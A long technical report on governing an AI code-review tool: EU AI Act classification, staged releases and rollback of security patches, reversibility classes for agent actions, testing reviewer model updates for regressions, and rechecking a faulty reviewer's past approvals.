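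An ordinary code-review tool is not high-risk. The list of high-risk uses in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* doesn't mention software development, but a review tool could qualify in two ways.

The first is as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Recitals guide interpretation of the Act, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that monitors a power grid's networks for intruders. This system is not high-risk because it only alerts staff and operates independently of the systems that control the grid.

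That reasoning fits a tool that comments on the grid operator's code better than one that can approve and install patches in the control system. The amended Act counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so an operator planning to let a tool patch the control system should get legal advice first.

The other route to high-risk status is employment, because Annex III includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A tool that finds flaws in code is not covered merely because people wrote the code. If the shop has the tool score its developers and uses the scores for promotions, the system is probably high-risk. The shop could then also take on the provider's duties, because it changed the tool's purpose. The same risk arises if an AI system rates individual reviewers on the planted errors described earlier, so the shop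 should use those results to improve the process rather than to rank staff.

The Act also covers safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. A tool that reviews a device's code during development is not normally part of the device.

The European Commission explains its reading of the Act in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describes the guidelines as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

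*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but the duty to keep logs still applies.

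### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's format is useful as a checklist, but it is not a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The version of 19 August 2026 expires on 19 February 2027. Its file name begins with "draft-sharif", which marks it as one person's proposal. Drafts adopted by an IETF working group normally have file names that begin with "draft-ietf".

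The draft also makes legal errors. It gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duty, although the EU had published the postponement in July, and it attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. Its payment-card references appear to use an older version's numbering. A vendor that advertises a log as "compliant with the IETF standard" because it follows this draft is wrong, since the draft is not a standard, and the buyer should check the vendor's other legal claims against the original texts.

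## Releasing changes in stages and rolling them back

An audit log helps a team trace a bad release but doesn't repair the systems running it. In a staged release, the team sends a change to a small share of systems first and widens the release only if they stay healthy. If the change causes problems, rollback returns the affected systems to their previous state. Both are harder with security patches than with ordinary changes, because a system without the patch is open to attack.

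### Stages and stop conditions

Engineers often call the stages rings and the first one a canary. The online shop could send a new version of its website to its staff, then to 1% of customers, then to 10%, then to everyone, waiting between stages to collect evidence. The stages limit how many people each bad change reaches, in addition to the daily cap on the tool's approvals, which limits how many bad changes get through.

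The team should write its stop conditions before the release and have a program enforce them, because people who want to finish a release tend to explain away a bad number. These would suit the shop:

| Signal | Stop the release if |
|---|---|
| Requests that end in an error | The rate is twice that of the old version |
| Refused invoice downloads | The shop refuses any accountant, or refuses customers twice as often as before |
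| Loading time | The slowest tenth of pages take 50% longer |
| Completed orders | They fall 10% below those of customers on the old version |
| Servers reporting their status | Any server in the stage goes silent |

The second condition is specific to this patch, which is supposed to refuse some downloads and might refuse too many. The last condition matters because a crashed server sends no error reports, so a screen without errors may mean nothing is running. The team should compare the new version with the old one over the same hours, since orders and errors both vary with the time of day.

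Meeting a stop condition only stops the release from reaching more systems. Rolling back the systems that already have the change is a separate decision, and for a security patch it is often the harder one.

### How large the first stage should be

A small first stage limits the damage but can easily miss a rare fault. If the systems in the stage are a random sample,

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(number of systems)

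For a patch that breaks one system in 500, the formula gives these results:

| Systems in the first stage | Chance that at least one breaks |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,500 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 99.8% |

If a patch breaks one in every 500 systems, a team that first releases it to 100 systems would see no failure 82% of the time and carry on. If the patch then went to 50,000 systems, about 100 would break. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first stage, the team would need to include about 1,500 systems (3 × 500, by the rule of three).

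Even 1,500 systems are too few if systems also fail for other reasons. Suppose one system in 500 crashes on an ordinary day. A stage of 1,500 would average about three crashes a day with a good patch and six with the bad one. A team that stops the release at seven crashes would stop a good patch 3% of the time but catch the bad one only 39% of the time. With 6,000 systems, the averages rise to 12 and 24, and stopping at 19 crashes would catch the bad patch 87% of the time.

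The shop has only a dozen servers, so it should count customers' visits rather than servers. This works for faults that depend on what a visitor does, but not for faults that depend on the server.

A random sample can also miss a small group that matters. If the shop has three accountants and sends the patch to a random 10% of users, there is a 73% chance that it reaches none of them. The shop should therefore deliberately include at least one accountant in the first stage, along with users who have unusual hardware or work in distant offices. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, Microsoft's Weston says that rings protect against "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors. They can do this only if the early rings are varied.

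### Faults that a short stage cannot show

A stage reveals only the faults that appear while it is running. If the accountants download invoices on the last day of the month, a patch released on the 3rd can pass a two-day stage and still lock them out four weeks later, even if all three accountants were in the first stage.

Some faults appear only under heavy load. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) attributes the Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026 to a bug, introduced in a July update, that had no visible effect until the load exceeded what Microsoft had tested. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* adds that newer servers were more vulnerable than those in the test labs. A release stage lasting a few days in July would have caught the bug only if it had included those newer servers at November's load.

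Other faults build up slowly. A program that leaks a little memory on each request may run for ten days before it crashes. A patch that writes the wrong tax code on invoices produces no error messages, and the shop may not notice until its next tax return. A patch that fails to close its vulnerability also appears to work normally.

The team can find some of these faults sooner by testing the new version on release day with the month-end downloads, a load equal to the year's busiest and the original exploit. It should also be able to return to the previous version for at least one full business cycle, which is a month for the shop, in case the remaining faults appear later.

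### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The best-known release without stages is the update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024. Its product, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows and frequently receives new rules for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values. The mismatch went unnoticed in tests and several earlier releases because their rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July update included a rule that did check that field, which made the program read past the end of its data and crash Windows.

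More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes (VentureBeat, *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*), but this didn't help computers that crashed every time they started. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* describes how staff had to go to each machine, start it in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online after ten days.

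A fault this common would almost certainly have shown up in a first stage of 100 machines. CrowdStrike already let customers choose when to install new versions of the program, but it treated the rule files as configuration and sent them to everyone. Teams should release both code and configuration in stages.

CrowdStrike now releases rule files to one group of systems, or ring, at a time, waiting after each, and rolls them back if it detects crashes, slow performance or a sharp rise in false detections. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that customers can also set separate update schedules for test and critical systems, or stay on a chosen version. Falcon can detect a crash loop and switch to a safe mode without human help, which addresses the problem that made the recovery slow. *One Year Later* doesn't give the number of bad updates the rings have stopped.

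According to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft also changed its rules and now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, in rings, with monitoring, and to test how they respond to incidents.

### Four ways to undo a change

"Rollback" can refer to several operations. If the plan is just "roll back if necessary", people have to work out during an outage which one they need. In the earlier example, the invoice patch went out in release 481.

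| Method | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reverting code | Put release 480 back on the servers | Any data that release 481 changed |
| Restoring data | Recover invoices that a clean-up script deleted | Possible loss of work done since the backup |
| Switching off a feature | Turn off invoice downloads and keep the rest of release 481 | The fault, and customers without downloads |
| Compensating | Warn and reimburse customers whose invoices went to strangers | The disclosure itself |

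**Reverting code.** Putting the old build back takes minutes, but the faulty change stays in the shared code and will return in the next release unless someone removes it there too. Going back from release 481 to release 480 also removes everything else that was new in 481. If that included three security patches, the holes they fixed would reopen, so the team should release each urgent security patch on its own.

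Old code may also not work with new data. Suppose the patch replaces the guessable invoice numbers with long random codes and deletes the numbers. Release 480 looks up invoices by number, so after a rollback it would find none. The team can avoid this by adding the codes in one release and deleting the numbers in a later one, when it no longer expects to roll back.

Restoring the whole database at noon from a midnight backup would lose the morning's orders. Restoring old data can also reverse security decisions. If the shop restores last week's table of accounts, an employee who left yesterday gets access back. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) similarly finds that correctly restoring an AI agent's saved state does not guarantee a secure recovery.

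**Switching off a feature** is often the fastest rollback method and the easiest to reverse, but it works only if developers built the switch beforehand.

Some effects can't be undone exactly, though a later action may compensate for them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes a sent email, which the sender can follow with a correction, from a settled payment, which it classes as irreversible. The paper points out that a more capable AI model can't make such effects easier to undo once the agent has acted. Changing the tools or delaying the irreversible step helps more. For example, the shop's clean-up script could hide invoices for 30 days before deleting them, so that recovering them in that period would require changing one setting instead of restoring data.

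### Why rolling back a security patch is different

Rolling back a security patch reopens the hole, as in the invoice example, and by then attackers may know how to exploit it. Anyone who has both versions of a program can compare them to find what the patch changed, and anyone can get both versions of open-source code or the shop's mobile app. The website's code is private, so attackers can learn less from its patch.

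Releasing a security patch in stages has a similar drawback, because all the shop's servers use the same database and an attacker can reach every invoice until the last server has the patch. Under the assumptions used earlier, an attack would cost $500,000 and has a 1% chance of happening each day, so stages that last half a day in total add $2,500 in expected losses. A patch tested for two days has a 5% chance of causing a $40,000 breakage, so stages can save at most $2,000. A rushed patch has a 20% chance, so stages can save up to $8,000. Stages are most useful for the patches that have had the least testing, which are also the ones people are most tempted to release to everyone at once.

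Most patches can go through ordinary stages. Microsoft disclosed 1,093 vulnerabilities in November 2026, and Help Net Security reports that attackers were already exploiting only one of them. Attackers can exploit more of them after studying the patches, so the stages should last days rather than months.

### Alternatives to rolling back

When a security patch breaks something, the team usually has other choices.

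| Option | State of the vulnerability | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | Open again | Risk of an attack | Attackers may have studied the patch |
| Temporary mitigation, such as switching off the feature | Closed, or harder to reach | Customers lose the feature | One may not exist |
| Isolation, such as allowing only staff to connect | Out of outsiders' reach | Customers lose the whole system | Useless against an attacker who is already inside |
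| Corrected patch | Closed | The breakage lasts until it is ready | The second patch may be wrong too |

A mitigation is not always available. In November, Broadcom fixed a critical flaw that let attackers bypass the login of vCenter, its software for managing virtual machines. KBY Technologies' *IT Morning Briefing, 25 November 2026* (2026) notes that Broadcom listed no workaround, so a team that rolled back the patch would have had to isolate the system. Isolation can be necessary even while a team installs a patch. The Hacker News' *Installing the Fix for an Exploited WordPress Flaw Can Expose Some Sites* (2026) reports that some websites remained open to attack during the update.

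Large vendors often issue a corrected patch. *Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft's September 2026 security update caused problems with Remote Desktop and virtual machines, and that Microsoft followed it with an emergency update. Microsoft's November update caused trouble for organisations that manage their licences with scripts, and the company released a correction for the affected devices on 13 November. These corrections let customers keep their protection, but customers have to put up with the faults until the correction arrives.

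Corrected patches need the same validation as the first ones. The network-equipment maker Zyxel had to patch the same flaw in its GS1900 switches again after researchers showed that the earlier patch did not block the exploit, according to The Hacker News' *Zyxel GS1900 Patch Fails to Block Zero-Day Exploit Allowing Root Command Execution* (2026).

### A decision procedure

When a released security patch causes harm, the team can take these steps in order:

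1. Stop the release from widening, but leave the patch on systems that still work.
2. Write down what broke, who is affected and what it costs per day.
3. Look for a way around the breakage that keeps the patch in place. If there is one, use it while someone writes a corrected patch.
4. If there isn't, switch off the vulnerable feature or isolate the system. Run the exploit to confirm that it now fails, then roll back.
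5. If neither is possible, multiply the daily chance of an attack by the loss it would cause, including customers' losses. Roll back only if the breakage costs more than that per day.
6. A named person approves the rollback and sets a time when it ends. Until then, the team watches for the attack, marks the vulnerability as open again and stops update bots from reinstalling the faulty patch.

In the case of the locked-out accountants, the procedure ends at step 3. A developer can export the month's invoices for them from the database in an hour, and the patch keeps protecting customers while the team corrects it.

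The decision to roll back is harder when a patch breaks logins. Suppose a patch to the login library locks out every customer, at a cost of $120,000 a day, and an attack through the old version would cost $2 million. The shop can't switch off logins or isolate the website, which has to be public. The expected daily loss from an attack equals the cost of the lockout when the daily chance of an attack is 6% ($120,000 ÷ $2 million). If nobody has published an exploit, the chance is probably lower and the shop should roll back. If attackers are using the flaw elsewhere, the shop should keep the patch and stay closed until it has a corrected one.

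### Systems that refuse old versions

Some systems don't allow rollback because an attacker could use it too. An old version of a phone's operating system still carries the manufacturer's signature, so a signature check alone would accept it. Someone who steals an updated phone could install last year's version and exploit a vulnerability that the manufacturer has since fixed.

To prevent this, many devices store a minimum version number in protected memory and refuse to start anything older. The manufacturer can raise the number but can't lower it. Android's boot system does this with a number called the rollback index. App stores are less strict and require only that each update have a higher version number than the last. The shop can't send customers the previous version of its mobile app, but it can publish the old code under a new number and wait for people to install it.

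A team using such systems should raise the minimum version only after the last stage has gone well, because until then it can still roll back. After that, it can only release a corrected patch or switch off features remotely, so the app needs remote switches before it ships.

### Reversibility Classes

Before each step, an AI agent that releases patches or repairs systems needs to know whether it could undo that step. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of reversibility and suggest a policy for each. The examples from the shop were added for this report.

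| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | Read the invoice code |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone | Edit a private draft after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further step leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Order a part that the shop can return for a fee |
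| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Remove a colleague's access |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | Publish a customer's invoice |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A security patch that attackers can download fails the third condition, so rolling it back can restore the old code exactly but not the old level of risk.

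### Restorations that erased later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether common undo methods do what people expect. In the file experiment, an agent edited a text file, and sometimes a colleague edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried to remove the agent's edit with one of three methods. They ran each combination on four versions of the file.

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Merge |
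|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored the file, 4 of 4 | Restored the file, 4 of 4 | Restored the file, 4 of 4 |
| In another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Removed only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |
| On the same line | Erased the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |

The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what. When it can't separate the two edits, it leaves the decision to a person.

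The Git experiment had similar results. Git is the program that most teams use to store their code's history, and the usual command for undoing the latest commit moves the branch back by one. This worked after an ordinary commit. But if a colleague had added a commit in the meantime, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this. When the agent's commit had completed a merge, the command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

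In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and a later user added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change also deleted the user's row. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compared the states before and after would have passed. In another test, the agent changed a value and the database saved the change immediately, so the command to cancel it had no effect. Recording the old value before the change, and restoring it only if nobody had changed that row since, did work.

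The shop could lose orders in the same way if a clean-up script goes wrong at 9:00 and the team restores the database at noon. The team should therefore check both that the damage is gone and that the morning's orders are still there.

### Limits of the study

The researchers used small, artificial cases to test particular claims about undoing changes, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often. No test included an edit made at the moment of a restoration, when real systems are most likely to go wrong. The published software only classifies actions. The backups, merges and checks were part of the researchers' test set-up, so a team would have to build its own.

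The class labels are also uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI help, and Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft labels. The disagreement was greatest over the 31 tools labelled R1. Sufi agreed on one and put the other 30 in a higher class. Much of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about who might see an effect, but a team shouldn't let an agent act alone just because a tool is labelled restorable.

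The classes did not reduce interruptions either. When the researchers replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before every write.

Requiring an undo path before each action can also make agents worse at their tasks. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) blocked customer-service agents from taking steps that their program found no adequate way to undo. Task scores improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type, and the stronger models often did worse. The scores don't measure how much harm the blocking prevented. The researchers also warn that the undo sequence their program finds is a hypothesis and doesn't prove that recovery would work.

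### How well agents' own undo functions work

AI coding tools usually have their own undo functions, but these have performed poorly in public reports. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 reports of people using recovery functions in 38 agent tools during real work. The run recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54, failed to recover in 45, and had an unclear outcome in 10. Rollback led to a full recovery in one case out of 15. In one report, undoing a bad edit in the coding tool Aider also erased the user's own unsaved work. In another, Kilo Code's "revert" function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents.

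Most of the reports came from public bug trackers, where people write when something has gone wrong, so these figures are not failure rates. The differences between functions are more informative, because all the reports share that bias to some degree. Saved logs led to a full recovery in 7 of 25 cases and never failed outright, because people could use them to find out what had happened and repair it themselves. None of the 38 tools could compensate for effects an agent had already caused in outside systems.

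Research on agents that keep information between tasks has also neglected recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none measured how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The count of 27 is an estimate, because two coders who separately labelled a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. It also combines undoing changes to an agent's memory, undoing a half-finished task and undoing effects in the outside world, which is the rarest form. Still, 269 of the works dealt with retrieving stored information, and labelling errors are far too small to explain that difference.

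A team should therefore base its recovery plan on its own release system and backups, and treat an agent's undo button as a convenience.

### What to save before a change

The team needs to save these things before each release:

- the previous version as a finished build, because a dependency may have disappeared by the time someone tries to build it again;
- the settings, permissions and network rules that went with it;
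- a database backup, and the old value of every row that a script will change;
- a hash of each changed file or record as it stood right after the change, so that a program can detect later edits before it restores anything;
- a list of outside effects, such as emails and payments, with the reference numbers needed to correct them;
- the exploit, to test whether the vulnerability is open after a rollback.

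The accounts that release changes should not be able to delete backups. An AI agent that can delete both a database and its backups can make a recoverable mistake permanent. Whoever restores the system also needs the backups' encryption keys, which should be stored somewhere that doesn't depend on that system.

### Rehearsing a rollback

In a rollback rehearsal, someone who did not write the change undoes it using only the written instructions. They work on a copy of the system with as much data as the real one, because a backup that takes two minutes to restore in a small test may take five hours at full size.

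The shop's team could rehearse by installing release 481 on the copy, placing ten test orders and changing a customer's address. The person rehearsing then returns the copy to release 480 and checks that the orders and the new address are still there. Next, they run the invoice exploit, which should work again. They switch off invoice downloads and run the exploit once more to confirm that it fails. If it still works, the team has learned before an emergency that its temporary mitigation doesn't block the exploit.

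Some rehearsals should take away a tool people expect to have. In July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could not use their normal update channel because their computers would not start. The shop could practise with its release system switched off, or with the usual engineer unavailable. Monthly rehearsals are reasonable, with an extra one after any change to the database structure or release system.

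### What to measure

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The release reaches its first system | A program or person recognises the fault |
| Time to restore | Someone recognises the fault | Tests confirm that the service works again |
| Share of rehearsals that succeed | All rehearsals, including abandoned ones | Those that removed the change, kept later work and met the time limit |

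The team should record whether a program, an employee or a customer detected each fault, because frequent customer reports mean that the stop conditions are missing faults. For security patches, it should also record how long each rollback left the vulnerability open.

A year of rehearsals gives only a rough success rate. If nine of ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98%. The reasons for failures are more useful than the rate. The team should repeat a failed rehearsal after fixing the cause.

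The team should report detection time and restoration time separately because they need different remedies. Release 481 went live on 3 December and the accountants discovered the fault on 31 December, so detection took 28 days. If exporting the invoices by hand took an hour, doing it twice as fast would save 30 minutes. An automatic test that downloads an invoice from an accountant's account after every release would have found the fault on the first afternoon.

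## Replacing a faulty AI reviewer and rechecking its approvals

A team can roll back a bad release in minutes, but it still has to replace the AI reviewer that approved the release and recheck the reviewer's other approvals. The reviewer may already have approved other changes with the same flaw, and it will probably approve the next one.

### How a reviewer changes when the team's code does not

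An AI reviewer consists of a model, the instructions the team gives it and the material it reads. A change in any of these can alter its verdicts. The team may not notice when the model changes, because companies often offer a model under an alias, a general name that points to whichever version they currently recommend. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) describe how DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. Of the nine AI companies they examined, only two published a list showing which version each alias stood for.

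A team can pin the model by requesting a specific dated version instead of an alias. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classifies a missing pin as a defect in the program that calls the model. But a company can still change its safety filters, hidden instructions or routing under the same version name, and none of the nine companies published enough for outsiders to confirm which version was answering. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 online model services, which were queried every hour for more than four months. Two of the companies said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

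Copilot's users can't pin a model, because GitHub chooses the models for Copilot's reviews. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) also let these reviews use outside sources such as issue trackers, and automatically applied the connections that teams had already set up for Copilot's coding agent, so a team's reviewer could start reading new material without the team changing anything. If the service that runs Copilot's search of the wider project fails, Copilot still posts a review, but without that search. It could then review the online shop's invoice page without reading the function that checks ownership.

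The best protection is to run a private test set every week on the reviewer, set up exactly as developers use it. If the score drops sharply between 5 and 12 October, the team knows roughly when the reviewer changed, even if nobody announced the change.

### Running the old and new versions on the same changes

A new model can be better on average and still fail at things its predecessor did well. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on short programming tasks. On one set of 164 tasks, the older models solved 43 to 125, and each newer model failed 10 to 17 of the tasks its predecessor had solved. These were small models, so the rate may be lower in the models teams use for reviews. Large companies' models have regressed too. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that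 Claude Haiku 3 preserved all the tests embedded in Python code, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them again.

Suppose the example team tests an old and a new version of its tool on the same 200 changes, half of them vulnerable.

| Changes in the test set | Old version right | New version right | Only the old right | Only the new right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 injection flaws | 38 | 40 | 0 | 2 |
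| 30 path traversal flaws | 24 | 29 | 1 | 6 |
| 30 missing access checks | 18 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| 100 safe changes | 90 | 95 | 3 | 8 |
| All 200 | 170 | 170 | 17 | 17 |

Each version judged 85% of the changes correctly, and each was right in half of their 34 disagreements. But the old version was right in 13 of their 14 disagreements about missing access checks. If the two versions were equally good at finding these flaws, each would be equally likely to be right in any disagreement, and a split this uneven would happen about once in 550 tries. This calculation is an exact form of McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results. Looking at four groups makes such a split in at least one of them up to four times as likely, but the chance is still below 1%.

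The new version catches 20% of missing access checks, down from 60%, and the shop's invoice flaw was a missing access check. A team that looked only at the totals might have preferred the new version because it raises half as many false alarms.

The team can also use both versions while the old one is still available. If a person checks every change that either version flags, they catch 89 of the 100 vulnerable changes, compared with 80 for the old version alone and 75 for the new one. The two versions also flag 13 of the 100 safe changes. Sheng and Lu tried sending only risky cases back to the old model, but their warning signals require access to a model's internals, which closed models don't provide.

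Chance can distort such comparisons. *PRECEPT* (2026) warns that a revision's effect can be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same agent, so the team should also run the old version twice and check how often its results differ.

The choice of test cases can distort the result too. Suppose the tool misses ten flaws, and the team rewrites its instructions and tests the new version on those same ten. If each run has an independent 80% chance of catching each flaw, the tool will catch about eight of them even if the new instructions make no difference. The team should choose its test cases before it sees either version's results.

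After this test, the team can run the new version silently on a month of real changes and have people check only those on which the two versions disagree. If the old version flags 114 changes and the new one flags 90, with 75 flagged by both, they disagree on 54, which take 27 hours to check at half an hour each. With only 20 vulnerable changes in the month, the trial is unlikely to reveal that the new version catches fewer flaws of one type. It can reveal problems with code unlike anything in the test set, but not flaws that both versions miss.

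### Statistical tests for adopting updates

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure for agents that change their own instructions, memory or tools. The team freezes the proposed update and tests it on cases that played no part in its design. It accepts the update only if performance clearly improves on at least one goal chosen beforehand and no protected ability gets worse by more than a set margin. The update must also pass fixed checks, such as limits on permissions, and then a limited release.

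Lonkar compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version, because small losses add up. Suppose the example team lets recall on missing access checks fall by up to three percentage points with each new version. After five updates, recall could fall from 60% to 45% without any update breaking the rule.

The procedure also corrects for an AI judge that overrates the new version, perhaps because of its style. Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten updates each, in which harmful updates lowered the true score by 10 points and the judge overrated updates by 25. A rule that used the judge's scores without correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, while a rule that first measured the judge's bias on a separate sample accepted none.

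Lonkar's simulation shows that a biased judge can cause a seemingly careful test to accept harmful updates. It does not show how often this happens, because Lonkar chose the size of the bias and did not test a real agent. When the judge overrated updates by only 10 points, the uncorrected rule accepted no harmful updates either. When the sample used to measure the bias was unrepresentative, the corrected rule accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns.

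The guarantee also requires a lot of data. In Lonkar's planning example, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 84,600 observations per measure for the first update alone, as many changes as the example team handles in seven years. Each type of flaw also needs its own measure, and each extra measure requires more cases. The example team can therefore copy the procedure's design but not its formulas.

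*AgentAssay* (2026) is designed to reduce the number of tests by stopping as soon as there is enough evidence. It reports a regression only if the drop in performance is unlikely to be due to chance and large enough to matter.

### Rechecking past approvals

Some blind spots will get past these tests. Suppose the example team runs the online shop, and a paid tester discovers that customers can read one another's delivery addresses through a new order-tracking page. The log shows that the tool cleared the change. The team plants five similar flaws and the tool misses all five, so the first miss was probably not bad luck. The team then takes these steps:

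1. Suspend the tool's binding approvals. On GitHub, an administrator can do this in the settings that turned them on. Someone should also dismiss the tool's approvals of changes that have not merged yet.
2. Define the affected pattern, which includes both the kind of code and the version of the reviewer. Here it is any change to a page that looks up a record by a number in the request, if the faulty model version cleared it. Planting variants of the flaw shows how far the blind spot extends.
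3. Query the log. Three months contain 2,658 clearances, and 240 match the pattern.
4. Rank the 240 changes by exposure.
5. Have people re-review them in that order. At 30 minutes each, this takes 120 hours.
6. Patch each flaw they find, with the usual validation.
7. Inform the people affected.

The ranking could look like this:

| Order | Where the code is | Changes | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live pages that anyone can open | 30 | 15 |
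| 2 | Live pages that require a customer login | 70 | 35 |
| 3 | Live pages for staff only | 110 | 55 |
| 4 | Code that is no longer live | 30 | 15 |

At 30 hours of review a week, the team needs four weeks for the whole list but finishes the first group by the middle of the first week. The last group still needs review because customers' data may have leaked while that code was live.

One reading of the 240 changes will not find every flaw. The tool missed about 12 vulnerable changes in those three months, and if ten of them are among the 240, reviewers who catch 60% of flaws will find about six. The team should therefore also extend its automatic test for the invoice flaw to every page that shows customers' records.

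The shop may be able to tell from its server logs whose addresses strangers requested. It should notify those customers once it has fixed the flaw, or sooner if they need to protect themselves. It should also check whether it has a legal deadline for notifying the authorities. The shop should tell the reviewer's supplier and any other teams that use the same reviewer, because their code may have the same flaw.

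The team should restore the tool's approvals only after a changed version catches new examples of the flaw and passes another silent trial.

### If the log lacks the model version

Suppose two model versions handled review requests during those three months and only one has the blind spot. Without a record of which version handled each request, the team can search only by the kind of code. If 630 clearances match, re-reviewing them takes 315 hours instead of 120. The team also can't safely limit the search to those three months, because it doesn't know when the faulty version came into use.

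The task is larger still if the kind of code doesn't help the team narrow down which clearances to recheck either, for example because a version of the reviewer sometimes skipped files at random. The team would then have to re-review all 2,658 clearances, which would take 1,329 hours, or about 22 months at 60 hours a month.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) could not identify the models behind the reviews it studied, and recommends publishing model versions and configurations for future tools. Copilot's overview comment gives the effort level of each review, so a team can at least separate quick reviews from thorough ones. To work out when the model changed, the team may have to rely on its weekly test scores.

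Another AI reviewer can help prioritize the 2,658 changes. GitHub estimates that a thorough Copilot review uses $0.25 to $5 of credits. At that price, reviewing them all would cost about $660 to $13,300, probably much less than the cost of 1,329 hours of staff time. People should first read the changes it flags. The team should not drop the others from the list unless the second reviewer has caught planted examples of the same flaw.

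### Losing a model without warning

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

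A team can also lose its reviewer for more ordinary reasons. For example, GitHub blocks Copilot's reviews when the budget for them runs out.

Whatever the cause, the merge rules should treat a missing review as a missing approval, so that the change waits for a person. Letting changes merge without review would keep work moving, but the changes are as risky as they were when the reviewer was working. In the 19 days from 12 June to 1 July, the example team would have merged about 630 unreviewed changes, roughly 13 of them vulnerable. An attacker could also get a harmful change merged just by making the reviewer fail, perhaps by using up its budget with pointless requests.

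People can take over approvals while the tool is being replaced if the team has limited it to low-risk files. If the tool normally approves 270 such changes a month, people would have to approve about 170 over 19 days, which would take about 28 hours at ten minutes each. If that is too much, reviewers can handle security patches first and leave edits to help pages for later.

A second AI reviewer can make this work easier, but only if the team tested it before the emergency. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so a team that had already tested Claude Opus 4.8 could have switched to it that evening. A reserve reviewer from another company, or an open model on the team's own servers, also protects against losing all of one supplier's models. The reserve should only advise until it has passed the same stages as the first tool, after which its approvals can be binding.

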